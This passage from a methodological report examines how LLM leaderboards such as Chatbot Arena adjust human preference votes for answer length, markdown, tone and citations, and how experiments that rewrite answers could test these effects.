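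Chatbot Arena's regression has one row for each battle. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand answer wins and 0 if the right-hand one does. Each AI model has a column containing 1 if the model is on the left, −1 if on the right, and 0 if not in the battle. A logistic regression of the outcomes on these columns gives the ordinary ranking.

Style control adds four columns, for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Each column contains the relative difference between the two answers:

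$$\frac{\text{attribute}_A - \text{attribute}_B}{\text{attribute}_A + \text{attribute}_B}$$

The formula divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the result is 20 divided by 1,020, or 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20 divided by 60, or 0.33. LMSYS chose this formula because twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable in the first pair but double the length in the second. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two pairs identically because it uses the absolute difference.

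The relative difference works less well for small counts. If one answer has no headers, the formula gives 1 whether the other has one header or twelve. The regression therefore can't distinguish light formatting from heavy formatting when the opposing answer has none.

LMSYS then applies a step it calls "normalize", without defining it in the text. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted ratings the same way for their own arena and standardized each relative difference over all battles to a standard deviation of 1. This fits LMSYS's remark that style coefficients need normalizing before they can be compared.

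Huang and colleagues counted tokens and markdown over every turn of the conversation, and set a feature to zero if neither answer had the attribute it measured. They removed code blocks before counting markdown, which matters because a hash sign marks a header in markdown but a comment in some programming languages.

The last step estimates the models' strengths β and the style coefficients γ together:

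$$\hat\beta, \hat\gamma = \arg\min_{\beta,\gamma} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(\sigma(X_i\beta + Z_i\gamma),\, Y_i\big)$$

For battle *i*, *X* holds the model columns, *Z* the style columns and *Y* the outcome. Minimizing the loss finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. Estimating model strengths and style effects together matters because a regression on length alone would attribute to length any advantage of the AI models that write long answers. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the model strengths.

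Arena estimates one length coefficient for all AI models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A shared coefficient is harder to manipulate because it is based on battles among many models. A developer who truncated one model's bad answers could hardly change it, so the model would receive only the standard adjustment for short answers. But Arena must assume that a given relative difference in length affects preferences equally, whichever model wrote the longer answer.

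### The coefficients

The coefficients LMSYS published in 2024 are in logits, the same units as the model strengths. The table converts them to arena points and to the expected win rate of an answer that exceeds an otherwise evenly matched rival by one standard deviation on the attribute.

| Attribute | Coefficient, length and markdown together | Win probability | Points | Coefficient, markdown only | Win probability | Points |
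|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 | – | – | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 | 0.111 | 52.8% | 19 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 | 0.044 | 51.1% | 8 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 | 0.056 | 51.4% | 10 |

With length as the only style attribute, its coefficient was 0.267.

LMSYS did not report how large a standard deviation is. Suppose it is 0.3 for the relative difference in length, the difference between a 390-token answer and a 210-token one. The 520-token answer would then be expected to beat the 500-token one 50.4% of the time, and the 40-token answer to beat the 20-token one 56.9% of the time. The relative difference cannot exceed 1, so even a much longer answer would be expected to beat an otherwise equal rival at most about 70% of the time.

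The markdown coefficients shrink when length enters because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Without length in the regression, lists receive credit for votes that went to longer answers. The omitted-variable formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much:

$$0.111 \approx 0.031 + 0.249 \times 0.32$$

The figure 0.32 is calculated from LMSYS's results, which don't report it directly. It means that, with the same models and other formatting equal, an answer one standard deviation ahead on lists was about a third of a standard deviation ahead on length. The same calculation gives about 0.15 for bold and 0.08 for headers. The length coefficient changes much less when formatting is added, from 0.267 to 0.249, because formatting explains few votes once the regression includes length.

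LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown was secondary. Length does predict votes better, but this result is less informative about how people react to formatting. The list coefficient of 0.031 applies to answers with equal token counts, so it excludes any votes an answer gains because turning prose into a list makes it longer. The formula is also insensitive to the amount of formatting, which may hide part of the association. The coefficients were reported without margins of error, so the small differences among lists, headers and bold may not be meaningful.

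### How the rankings changed

Small coefficients can still move a model many places if its style differs consistently from its rivals'. These are some of the changes that LMSYS reported for the overall ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
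| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus rises further when the regression controls for markdown alone than when it also controls for length. Without length in the regression, the markdown coefficients pick up part of length's effect and are larger, so a model that uses little markdown gets a larger upward adjustment. Opus apparently used less markdown than the length of its answers would suggest, and adding length to the regression reduced its adjustment.

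On prompts the arena classed as hard, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th. The full adjustment kept Llama 3.1 405B in 6th place overall and moved it only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS described it as rising substantially.

The changes in rank may exaggerate the changes in score. Five of the models in LMSYS's table shared 6th place before the adjustment, because the arena gives models the same rank when their scores aren't clearly different. When scores are this close, a model can drop a dozen places after a modest loss of points. LMSYS's tables give ranks without scores, so they don't show how many points Grok-2-mini lost.

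The small models fell and the Claude models rose in the adjusted ranking, which matched the suspicion that had prompted the analysis but is weak support for the method. Dubois and colleagues could check their adjusted ranking against human votes, but LMSYS was adjusting the human votes themselves and had no outside measure of substance. Questions with known answers could have provided one, at least for accuracy.

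### Sentiment and emoji

In April 2025 Chen and colleagues added the tone of the answers to the regression. They counted emoji and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort each AI model's side of a conversation into one of five categories from very negative to very positive. They estimated the coefficients twice, once with the original four attributes in the regression and once without them.

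| Attribute | With length and markdown | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, 0.2381, or about 41 points. The coefficients were 0.0290 for headers, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold. The largest tone coefficient, for negative answers, corresponds to a loss of only about 7 points, and emoji made almost no difference. The coefficients for positive and neutral tones shrank by a third or more when length and markdown were added to the regression, which suggests that cheerful answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

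Tone seems much more important without adjustment. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Much of this gap could come from differences between the AI models that write in each tone, which only the regression takes into account.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the very negative answers are often replies to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult and dislikes an AI model that holds back. The single coefficient for very negative tone is close to zero because it averages these requests with others in which rudeness would lose the vote.

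The tone labels may also partly reflect an answer's substance. The instructions to Gemini defined a negative tone as slightly dismissive or mildly critical, which could describe a refusal to help. Voters who reject a refusal may have wanted an answer, but the regression would count their votes as evidence that they dislike a negative tone.

Controlling for sentiment as well as style lowered Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but Arena does not seem to have added it to the standard adjustment. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry for it. Huang and colleagues used only the original four attributes when they followed Arena's method in October 2026.

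### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Visitors to the text leaderboard therefore see an estimate of how models would compare if their answers had the same style, unless they switch the control off.

LMSYS justified the adjustment as a way to bring scores closer to a model's "intrinsic ability". It also acknowledged that style is part of what people prefer, and wanted readers to see the effects of style and content separately. Arena still publishes raw and adjusted versions of its text, vision, search and document rankings. Publishing both is sensible, since someone choosing a chat model for its users may care about the raw ranking, while someone worried about padding may prefer the adjusted one. The default still matters because many readers will look at only one version.

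The default also affects what developers gain from changing a model's style. Suppose a developer shortens a model's answers by one standard deviation relative to its rivals', removing only padding. At the 2024 coefficient, style control adds 43 points to the model's score to compensate. If the true effect of length at fixed content were 0.05, as in the previous section's invented example, the change in votes would lower the unadjusted score by only about 9 points, so the adjusted score would rise by roughly 35. When the length coefficient is overestimated, developers therefore gain more from shortening answers than voters' reactions justify.

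Arena does not apply the same adjustment to every leaderboard. In August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard, which covers AI models that look up information on the web. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in chat, and it wanted to study those effects first. A long answer with many citations may be more useful for research than for a casual question, so a coefficient estimated from chat votes could be the wrong correction for search.

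In May 2026 Arena added two more controls to the regressions for its text, vision, search and document rankings. It had begun turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. One control accounts for voters favoring the answer on the left in these battles, and the other for models doing better when the earlier replies in the chat came from a model by the same developer.

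Correcting for screen position requires weaker assumptions than correcting for length. If the platform assigns models to the two sides at random, answers on the left are no better on average than those on the right, so any advantage for the left must come from its position. Length depends on which model wrote the answer, so longer answers may also be better on average.

Arena says it uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because such terms are easy to add. LMArena's current public code handles style through a general extension for features of a battle. The regression also gives more weight to battles between models that are rarely paired. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), states that this weighting keeps scores unbiased however often the platform draws each model. The weighting adjusts for how often models are paired, so it can't correct for the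 reasons one answer is longer than another.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* calls the style coefficients "fairly stable" over time, based on votes that include a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. The release also contains the token and markdown counts, so other researchers can rerun the adjustment. This stability makes it unlikely that the 2024 coefficients were a fluke of one batch of votes. But the coefficients may not measure an effect of length, because they would also be stable if more thorough answers were consistently longer.

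### The planned randomized trials

Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that unobserved confounders could affect their results, and said they looked forward to running randomized trials of "length, markdown, and more".

Arena does not appear to have published such a trial. Chen and colleagues again had only observational data when they extended the method eight months later. Arena's copy of the 2024 post still contains the plan, with no update or link to results. The changelog records new models, filters, weights and controls up to late October 2026, but no experiment that randomized the length or formatting of answers. It covers only changes to the leaderboard, so it could omit a trial that Arena ran for research and never used in the rankings.

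Arena showed that it can run experiments on its platform when it converted a tenth of ordinary chats into battles, which changed what many visitors saw and exposed two biases in their votes. Arena could similarly randomize whether markdown is displayed. Testing length would be harder, because the content would have to stay the same while the length changed.

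## How regression estimates vary across arenas, specifications and people

Until an arena randomizes style, researchers can at least test how much the style coefficients change when they use different controls, arenas or voters. If a coefficient changes a lot, it reflects the analyst's choices as well as the voters' preferences. Even a stable coefficient may be biased, because every version of the regression could leave out the same confounder.

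### Three estimates for bold text

Zilinskas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 137,293 decisive votes from the French arena. Excluding three AI models with fewer than 100 battles each left 137,113 votes on 116 models. They fitted a style-controlled Bradley–Terry regression several times with different controls. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose with a lead of one standard deviation on each attribute. Every column accounts for which model wrote each answer.

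| Attribute | Entered alone | With other formatting | With formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the three estimates for bold imply that the one with more bold text wins 55.9%, 54.3% or 52.6% of the time.

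The language controls in the last column measure readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Some answers lacked these measurements, so this column uses only 127,092 battles. The smaller sample does not explain the drop, because the regression with formatting alone gives +20.4% for bold in the same battles.

As in LMSYS's regression, the estimates shrink because the attributes often occur together. The +11.0% applies to an answer with more bold than its rival but the same length, headers, lists and measured language. It is probably the closest of the three estimates to the effect at fixed content, because length and vocabulary are crude proxies for content. But controlling for these proxies nearly halves the estimate, so better measures of content, such as whether the answer is correct, might reduce it further.

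The +8.3% estimate for length is harder to interpret. One of the language controls is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls almost automatically as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. Its estimate is −26.3%, so it may have absorbed part of the association between length and winning. The length estimate also changed more than the bold estimate when Zilinskas and colleagues kept only battles between randomly chosen models. It fell to +5.0%, while the estimate for bold was +12.4%.

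A second measure of vocabulary, which counts different words within a moving window of 50 words, hardly depends on length. It was associated with 16.8% higher odds of being preferred, more than any formatting attribute in the full regression. Zilinskas and colleagues do not interpret this as a taste for rich vocabulary, since specialized terms that fit the topic would also raise the measure.

Rankings also depend on which controls the regression includes. GPT-5.3 rises 18 places when the regression controls for formatting, and 43 places when it also controls for length and language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls 19 places with formatting alone and 48 with all three. Adding length and language barely improves the regression's accuracy, from 63.5% of battles predicted correctly to 64.2%, so the votes provide little basis for preferring one of these rankings over the other.

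### How much depends on which model wrote the answer

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favor certain formats, such as lists, links, bold text and emoji. It also reports that a reward model can pick up a significant format bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased. Formatted answers could also win often because the AI models that format heavily are better in other ways.

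The French data show how large this difference can be. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted their full regression with and without the models' strengths:

| Attribute | Without model strengths | With model strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Vocabulary variety (50-word window) | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Average sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

On the log-odds scale, stable differences between models account for about 59% of the association between bold text and human preference, and 89% of that for sentence length. Long sentences seemed to be preferred mostly because the models that write them win more often.

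Including model strengths in a regression does not account for a model that is especially good at one subject and writes longer answers about it. Comparing two answers from the same model comes closer to doing so. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 crowdworkers held short conversations with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four different models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after accounting for the model, the position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points.

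Later in the conversations, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model, and the figure for length was only 1.84 points. That is a third of the figure from the start of the conversations, perhaps because two samples from one model draw on the same knowledge and so probably differ less in quality. But people may also rate answers differently late in a conversation, and two samples from one model tend to be closer in length. If the researchers recalculated the standard deviation for these pairs, it would cover fewer words, which could also shrink the figure.

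### Why the French and Arena coefficients are not comparable

LMSYS's 2024 coefficient for bold, 0.019, corresponds to 1.9% higher odds, against 11.0% in the full French regression. The two figures don't show how much more French voters care about bold, because the studies use different controls and measure differences in bold differently. LMSYS divided the difference between two answers by their total, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference. The French study therefore treats a lead of two bold spans to none the same as a lead of 30 to 28, while LMSYS's formula gives 1 for the first and 0.03 for the second. As a result, a standard deviation represents different things in the two studies.

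*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses plain counts on Arena's own votes, so its results can show how much the formula matters. The data are English battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. The simplest regression controls for the model, tone and readability, and gives coefficients of 0.091 for bold and 0.086 for length. These correspond to 9.5% and 9.0% higher odds, close to the French +11.0% and +8.3%. The comparison is approximate because Caoui's unit is the standard deviation of single answers rather than of differences between two answers.

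The length coefficient was 13 times the bold coefficient in LMSYS's regression, but the two are about equal in Caoui's. The regressions' different formulas are a likelier explanation than Caoui's partly newer data. The average answer had almost three times as much bold in 2025 as in 2024, but LMArena described its own coefficients as fairly stable up to mid-2025. LMSYS's conclusion that length matters far more than formatting seems to depend partly on how it measured differences in length and formatting.

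The formula also changes what the regression predicts for a particular battle, even though LMSYS and Caoui both use votes from the same website. Suppose one answer has 390 tokens and its otherwise equal rival has 210. If a standard deviation of LMSYS's relative difference is 0.3, as in the previous section's example, the longer answer leads by one standard deviation, and LMSYS's coefficient gives it a 56.2% chance of winning. In Caoui's data a standard deviation of length is roughly 1,200 tokens, so the same lead is only about 0.15 standard deviations, and the longer answer's chance is 50.3%.

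### Other arenas

Huang and colleagues copied Arena's formula and its four attributes, so their coefficients can be compared with LMSYS's. Their arena tested chat models that AI agents had trained. It collected 795 usable votes in the first of two stages and 1,096 in the second.

| Attribute | Stage 1 (95% interval) | Stage 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
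| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

In Stage 1, lists and bold have larger coefficients than length, the opposite of LMSYS's result. In Stage 2, length has the largest coefficient, as it does in LMSYS's result, and bold has no detectable association with winning. Both orders are weak evidence because, with about a thousand votes, the intervals are wide. The two stages are compatible with the same underlying length coefficient, and LMSYS's 0.249 lies inside both intervals for length. The difference between the list coefficients and LMSYS's 0.031 is harder to attribute to chance, because both intervals for lists lie entirely above that value.

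After Stage 1, each AI agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased its model's median answer length from 61 to 508 tokens. The model's style-controlled rating rose by 172 points relative to a reference model that took part in both stages. If the longer answers had won only because of their length, and the style adjustment were accurate, this rating should have stayed about the same. The new answers probably also contained more of what people wanted, as one would expect with such a large increase in length. But the agent had retrained the whole model, so length was not the only change. Another model gained 98 points while its median answer length stayed at about 320 tokens.

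When AI models search the web before answering, their answers can also differ in another visible attribute, citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such models. Using relative differences as LMSYS did, they estimated a coefficient of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. They then had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

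An irrelevant citation contains no information about the claim it follows, so useful content explains its coefficient less easily than it explains the coefficient for length. The result suggests that many voters respond to seeing a citation without opening it. But answers with more irrelevant citations may also make more claims, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their whole analysis as correlational.

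Scale AI controls for loading time as well as length and markdown, and its technical report shows how each control alone changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 1st to 4th with the length control but stays 1st with the markdown control. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, ranks 9th without controls, 5th with the markdown control, 10th with the length control, and 9th with all the controls together.

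Controlling for loading time lowers the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. Scale AI suggests that voters may mistake a delay for careful work, but this model's delay comes from additional reasoning. If that reasoning improves the answers, controlling for the delay removes some of the improvement from the model's score. In Scale AI's data, reasoning helped on harder prompts and made little difference on the easier ones that most users wrote.

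### Different conversations and tasks

A single coefficient for each attribute can also hide large differences within one arena. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a lead in bold went with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7.4% when they voted after several. With length and language in the regression, these figures fell to 15.8% and 3.1%. The association for length fell much less, from 10.9% after one exchange to 7.7% after several, and that difference could be due to chance.

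Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers influence voters who have little other information, and matter less once voters have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. They note that users decide whether to continue, so conversations with follow-ups also differ from single-question ones in other ways. The counting method may also contribute, because the study uses the total number of bold spans in all of a model's answers before the vote. A lead of ten spans is harder to notice when it is spread over five answers than when it is all in one.

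Code blocks had almost no association with winning overall. But when Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by task, having more code blocks than the competing answer was associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks. A ranking that uses one coefficient for all prompts would make almost no adjustment for code blocks in either kind of task. The estimate for bold was positive in eight of nine tasks, all except translation. It was also positive in all 14 subject areas, ranging from +15.0% for education to +63.7% for politics.

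These splits are exploratory. The study assigned prompts to tasks using a keyword list that it did not validate on these data, and about a third of the prompts ended up in "other". It also reports 45 combinations of task and attribute without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about two would appear significant even if none of the associations were real.

Miroyan and colleagues found that, in search, the length coefficient was less than half as large for simple factual questions (0.156) as for all questions together (0.334). In the PRISM ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that participants gave length more weight after long prompts and in conversations about controversial topics.

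### Does the preference for length level off or reverse?

Extra length seems to matter most when answers are short. In the French battles, a one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when answers were shorter, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were above the median length. This supports the curves that Arena and AlpacaEval use, which both give less weight to an extra 100 tokens when the answers are already long or the gap in length is already large.

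The arena data show no sign that the curve turns downward after levelling off, as it could if people eventually found an answer too long. Huang and colleagues found that the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in Stage 1. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as its rival, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. In Scale AI's figures for gaps of 2,000 tokens, the longer answer has a 67% win rate and the shorter 20%. That gives the longer answer about 77% of decisive votes if the two sides of the screen are equivalent.

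But a large gap in length can mean that one answer was far too short, not that the other was too long. In Stage 1 of Huang and colleagues' arena, a fifth of the answers from the lowest-rated model had fewer than 150 characters. If an answer seven times as long beats one of these, that does not show that people like very long answers. To find a reversal in the preference for length, researchers would need many battles between an adequate answer and a bloated one.

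Trained annotators may judge length differently from arena visitors. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, had 29 professional annotators compare answers to Chinese prompts, three at a time. Each completed about 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look up facts. In two of the three sets of answers they judged, the ones they preferred were slightly shorter on average than the ones they rejected, and in the third they were slightly longer:

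| Judge and prompts | Preferred answers (characters) | Rejected answers (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, prompts from public datasets | 438 | 454 |
| Annotators, instructions from real users | 437 | 446 |
| Annotators, training data | 440 | 433 |
| GPT-4o, training data | 458 | 394 |

The annotators thus showed no general preference for longer answers, while GPT-4o's preferred answers were 16% longer than its rejected ones. These averages don't show whether the preference reverses when the length gap is large, because they could come from annotators who liked slightly longer answers and disliked very long ones, or from annotators who ignored length. They are still a reason to doubt that the arena coefficients apply to people who read slowly and check facts.

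### Differences between people

An average coefficient for length could describe a mild preference that everyone shares, or a mixture of people who want detail and people who want brevity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu could study this directly because PRISM participants held a median of six conversations. They measured ratings in units of each person's spread and estimated an average weight on length of 0.23. The stable part of this weight had a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, an assumption of the statistical model, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

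Participants' written comments on the answers support the idea that these differences are real. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. According to the regression, someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6.2 points lower, enough to cancel the average of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers' text search found at least one such request from only 7% of participants. The pattern was weaker but still held when they used only requests from earlier conversations.

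Caoui finds much more disagreement among Arena's voters. In a version of the model that lets tastes differ between people and between prompts, the coefficient for length has an average of 0.694 and a standard deviation between people of 1.098, so about 26% of people would prefer shorter answers on a typical prompt. The coefficient for bold has an average of 0.103 and a standard deviation of 0.680, so about 44% would prefer less bold text.

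Caoui's estimate of how much people differ rests on less direct evidence. Arena's data contain about 1.5 battles per user or session, so few people vote often enough to reveal a stable taste. Caoui infers differences between people largely from patterns of wins and losses that a single shared taste could not produce. The model also assumes that each person's preference changes linearly with length. If the true preference levels off, very long answers will lose more often than the model predicts, and the model may count those losses as evidence that some people dislike length. The average coefficient rose from 0.086 to 0.491 when Caoui first allowed tastes to differ between people, which may reflect this problem. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the logarithm of the word count, which allows for leveling off, and found less variation between people. The answers in their study were also short, with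 a median of 57 words, so participants had less reason to object to length.

To adjust for each voter's taste, an arena would need far more votes from each person. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu split each participant's conversations into two random halves, the weights they estimated from one half were almost unrelated to those from the other, with an average correlation of 0.02 across all features. Personal information improved the prediction of a participant's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without it improved the prediction by 1.11 points.

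### Benchmarks as a test of the adjustment

If style control removes the influence of presentation and leaves substance, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks that do not use human votes, including GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many tests). The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and three versions of the French ranking.

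| Benchmark | Models in both | Raw ranking | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

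Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but every 95% interval for the change included zero. For the Epoch index, the interval ran from a loss of 0.079 to a gain of 0.054. The seven results are not independent, because every comparison uses the same French votes and the benchmarks partly measure the same abilities. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than seven independent coin tosses all landing on the same side, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries.

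The check also excludes GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved furthest among the examples from the live leaderboard, because neither was among the 38 models matched with the Epoch index. Agreement with another arena was also inconclusive. Formatting control slightly raised the correlation with four versions of Arena's ranking, but the intervals again included zero. Huang and colleagues found a correlation with benchmark progress of 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it, among only ten models.

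Even with hundreds of models, benchmark agreement could not show whether the style coefficients are correct. Suppose voters preferred bold text even when it didn't improve the answer, and the most capable models used the most of it. The raw votes would then happen to rank the models well by capability, and an accurate correction for bold would make the agreement worse. If the most capable models were terse, even an excessive correction for length could improve the agreement. In the French data, models that formatted more had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but formatting may have influenced the votes behind those ratings.

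The check can test only whether an adjusted ranking is a better guide to the abilities that these benchmarks measure. The French data give no reason to prefer the adjusted ranking when choosing a model for scientific or mathematical work. They do not show whether it better reflects the substance of answers to everyday requests, such as advice or a letter, because none of the seven benchmarks closely matched those requests.

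## How experiments that rewrite answers are designed

Researchers can change an answer's style and collect new votes, but what they learn depends on how they edit the answers, how they show them to raters and how many people vote.

### Ways to change style

| Method | What stays fixed | What else may change | Effect it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing markdown by rule | Every word | Grouping, order, readability | Formatting at fixed content |
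| Editing by hand | The facts, if the editor is careful | Tone, clarity, emphasis | Length or formatting at fixed content |
| Rewriting by a language model | The topic and most claims | Facts, spelling, vocabulary, tone | Fixed-content effect if no facts change, otherwise closer to the total effect |
| Regenerating to a word target | The prompt and the AI model | Anything in the answer | Total effect of lengthening |

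A short script can delete the hash signs, asterisks and list markers from an answer without changing the words. Adding markdown is harder to script, because a script can't tell which words deserve bold or where a new section should start, so most of these experiments start from formatted answers. Stripping can produce text that nobody would write. Without its bullets, a list of egg-boiling times becomes a string of fragments, and voters may mark the answer down more for the fragments than for the missing bullets.

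Scripts can shorten answers too, but only by deleting content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cut 25 long answers at sentence boundaries, reducing their average length from 485 words to 182. Because the cuts removed most of each answer, comparing the original and shortened versions tested whether AI judges recognized a complete answer but couldn't isolate the effect of length.

A human editor can turn fragments back into sentences, or cut the padding from an answer while keeping useful details, such as a note on altitude. Hand editing is the most natural way to study the effect of length while keeping content fixed, but it is slow, so experiments that use it tend to have few texts. Editors will also disagree about what counts as padding. Having two editors separately edit the same answers would show how much the result depends on the editor.

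Language models can edit thousands of answers for a few dollars, but researchers have less control over what changes. To vary length, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". When a text was phrased as a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used similar instructions. In its example for length, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day, gives jogging and cycling as examples, mentions the stress hormone cortisol, and is more technical. A person who preferred it might have liked the extra facts or the scientific tone rather than the length. A safer instruction would list the facts in the original and tell the model to keep all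 of them and add none.

Researchers can also adjust a language model's internal features while it writes, a technique called steering. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes this for experiments with human readers, but warns that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and will probably disturb related features of the text.

Regenerating an answer gives up on fixed content altogether. The *JudgmentBench* researchers used this method on legal documents written by an AI model, after finding that their better documents were nearly always the longer ones. They kept each better document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

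$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where *w_E* is the word count of the better document and *w_B* that of the original weaker one. If the better document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would need 2,000. The weaker document would then be 500 words longer than its rival instead of 500 words shorter. The prompt still asked for the same level of quality, but a model that has twice as much space will probably cover more points.

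Researchers can also select existing texts instead of editing them. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) considers how to choose texts with and without an attribute so that the two groups are otherwise similar. For AI answers, this would mean searching a large collection for long and short answers with the same content. Every answer would be unedited model output, but the content could be matched only as well as the researchers could measure it.

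### Checking that the edit worked

A model can fail to make even a simple edit, such as lengthening an answer. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a base answer and an expanded version for each of 50 questions. The expanded versions averaged 178 words and the base answers 64, but in 16 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each judge by which answer was actually longer. This avoids mislabeling the pairs, but those 16 don't test the effect of adding filler to an answer.

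*JudgmentBench* checked the length of the new documents before any rater saw them. The researchers accepted the first complete document that was within 5% of the target length and longer than the competing document. If a document missed the target, they adjusted the requested word count in proportion to the error and tried again. They also told the model not to mention the length requirement, because doing so could have revealed the manipulation.

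Checking that nothing else changed is harder. To check that a rewrite changed the length but not the content, someone who doesn't know the study's purpose could list the factual claims in both versions and compare the lists. Reber and colleagues read samples of their rewrites and found that some attributes made no sense for some texts. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes had no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

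They also checked numerically whether the rewrites changed only the intended attribute. If so, reversing a rewrite should restore the original score. In one dataset, the scores of answers rewritten twice for sentiment had clearly shifted from those of the originals, so the rewrites had changed something else. An experiment with people could use the same check by asking raters to choose between original answers and their twice-rewritten versions. If either version wins clearly more than half of the votes, the rewriting process itself affects preferences.

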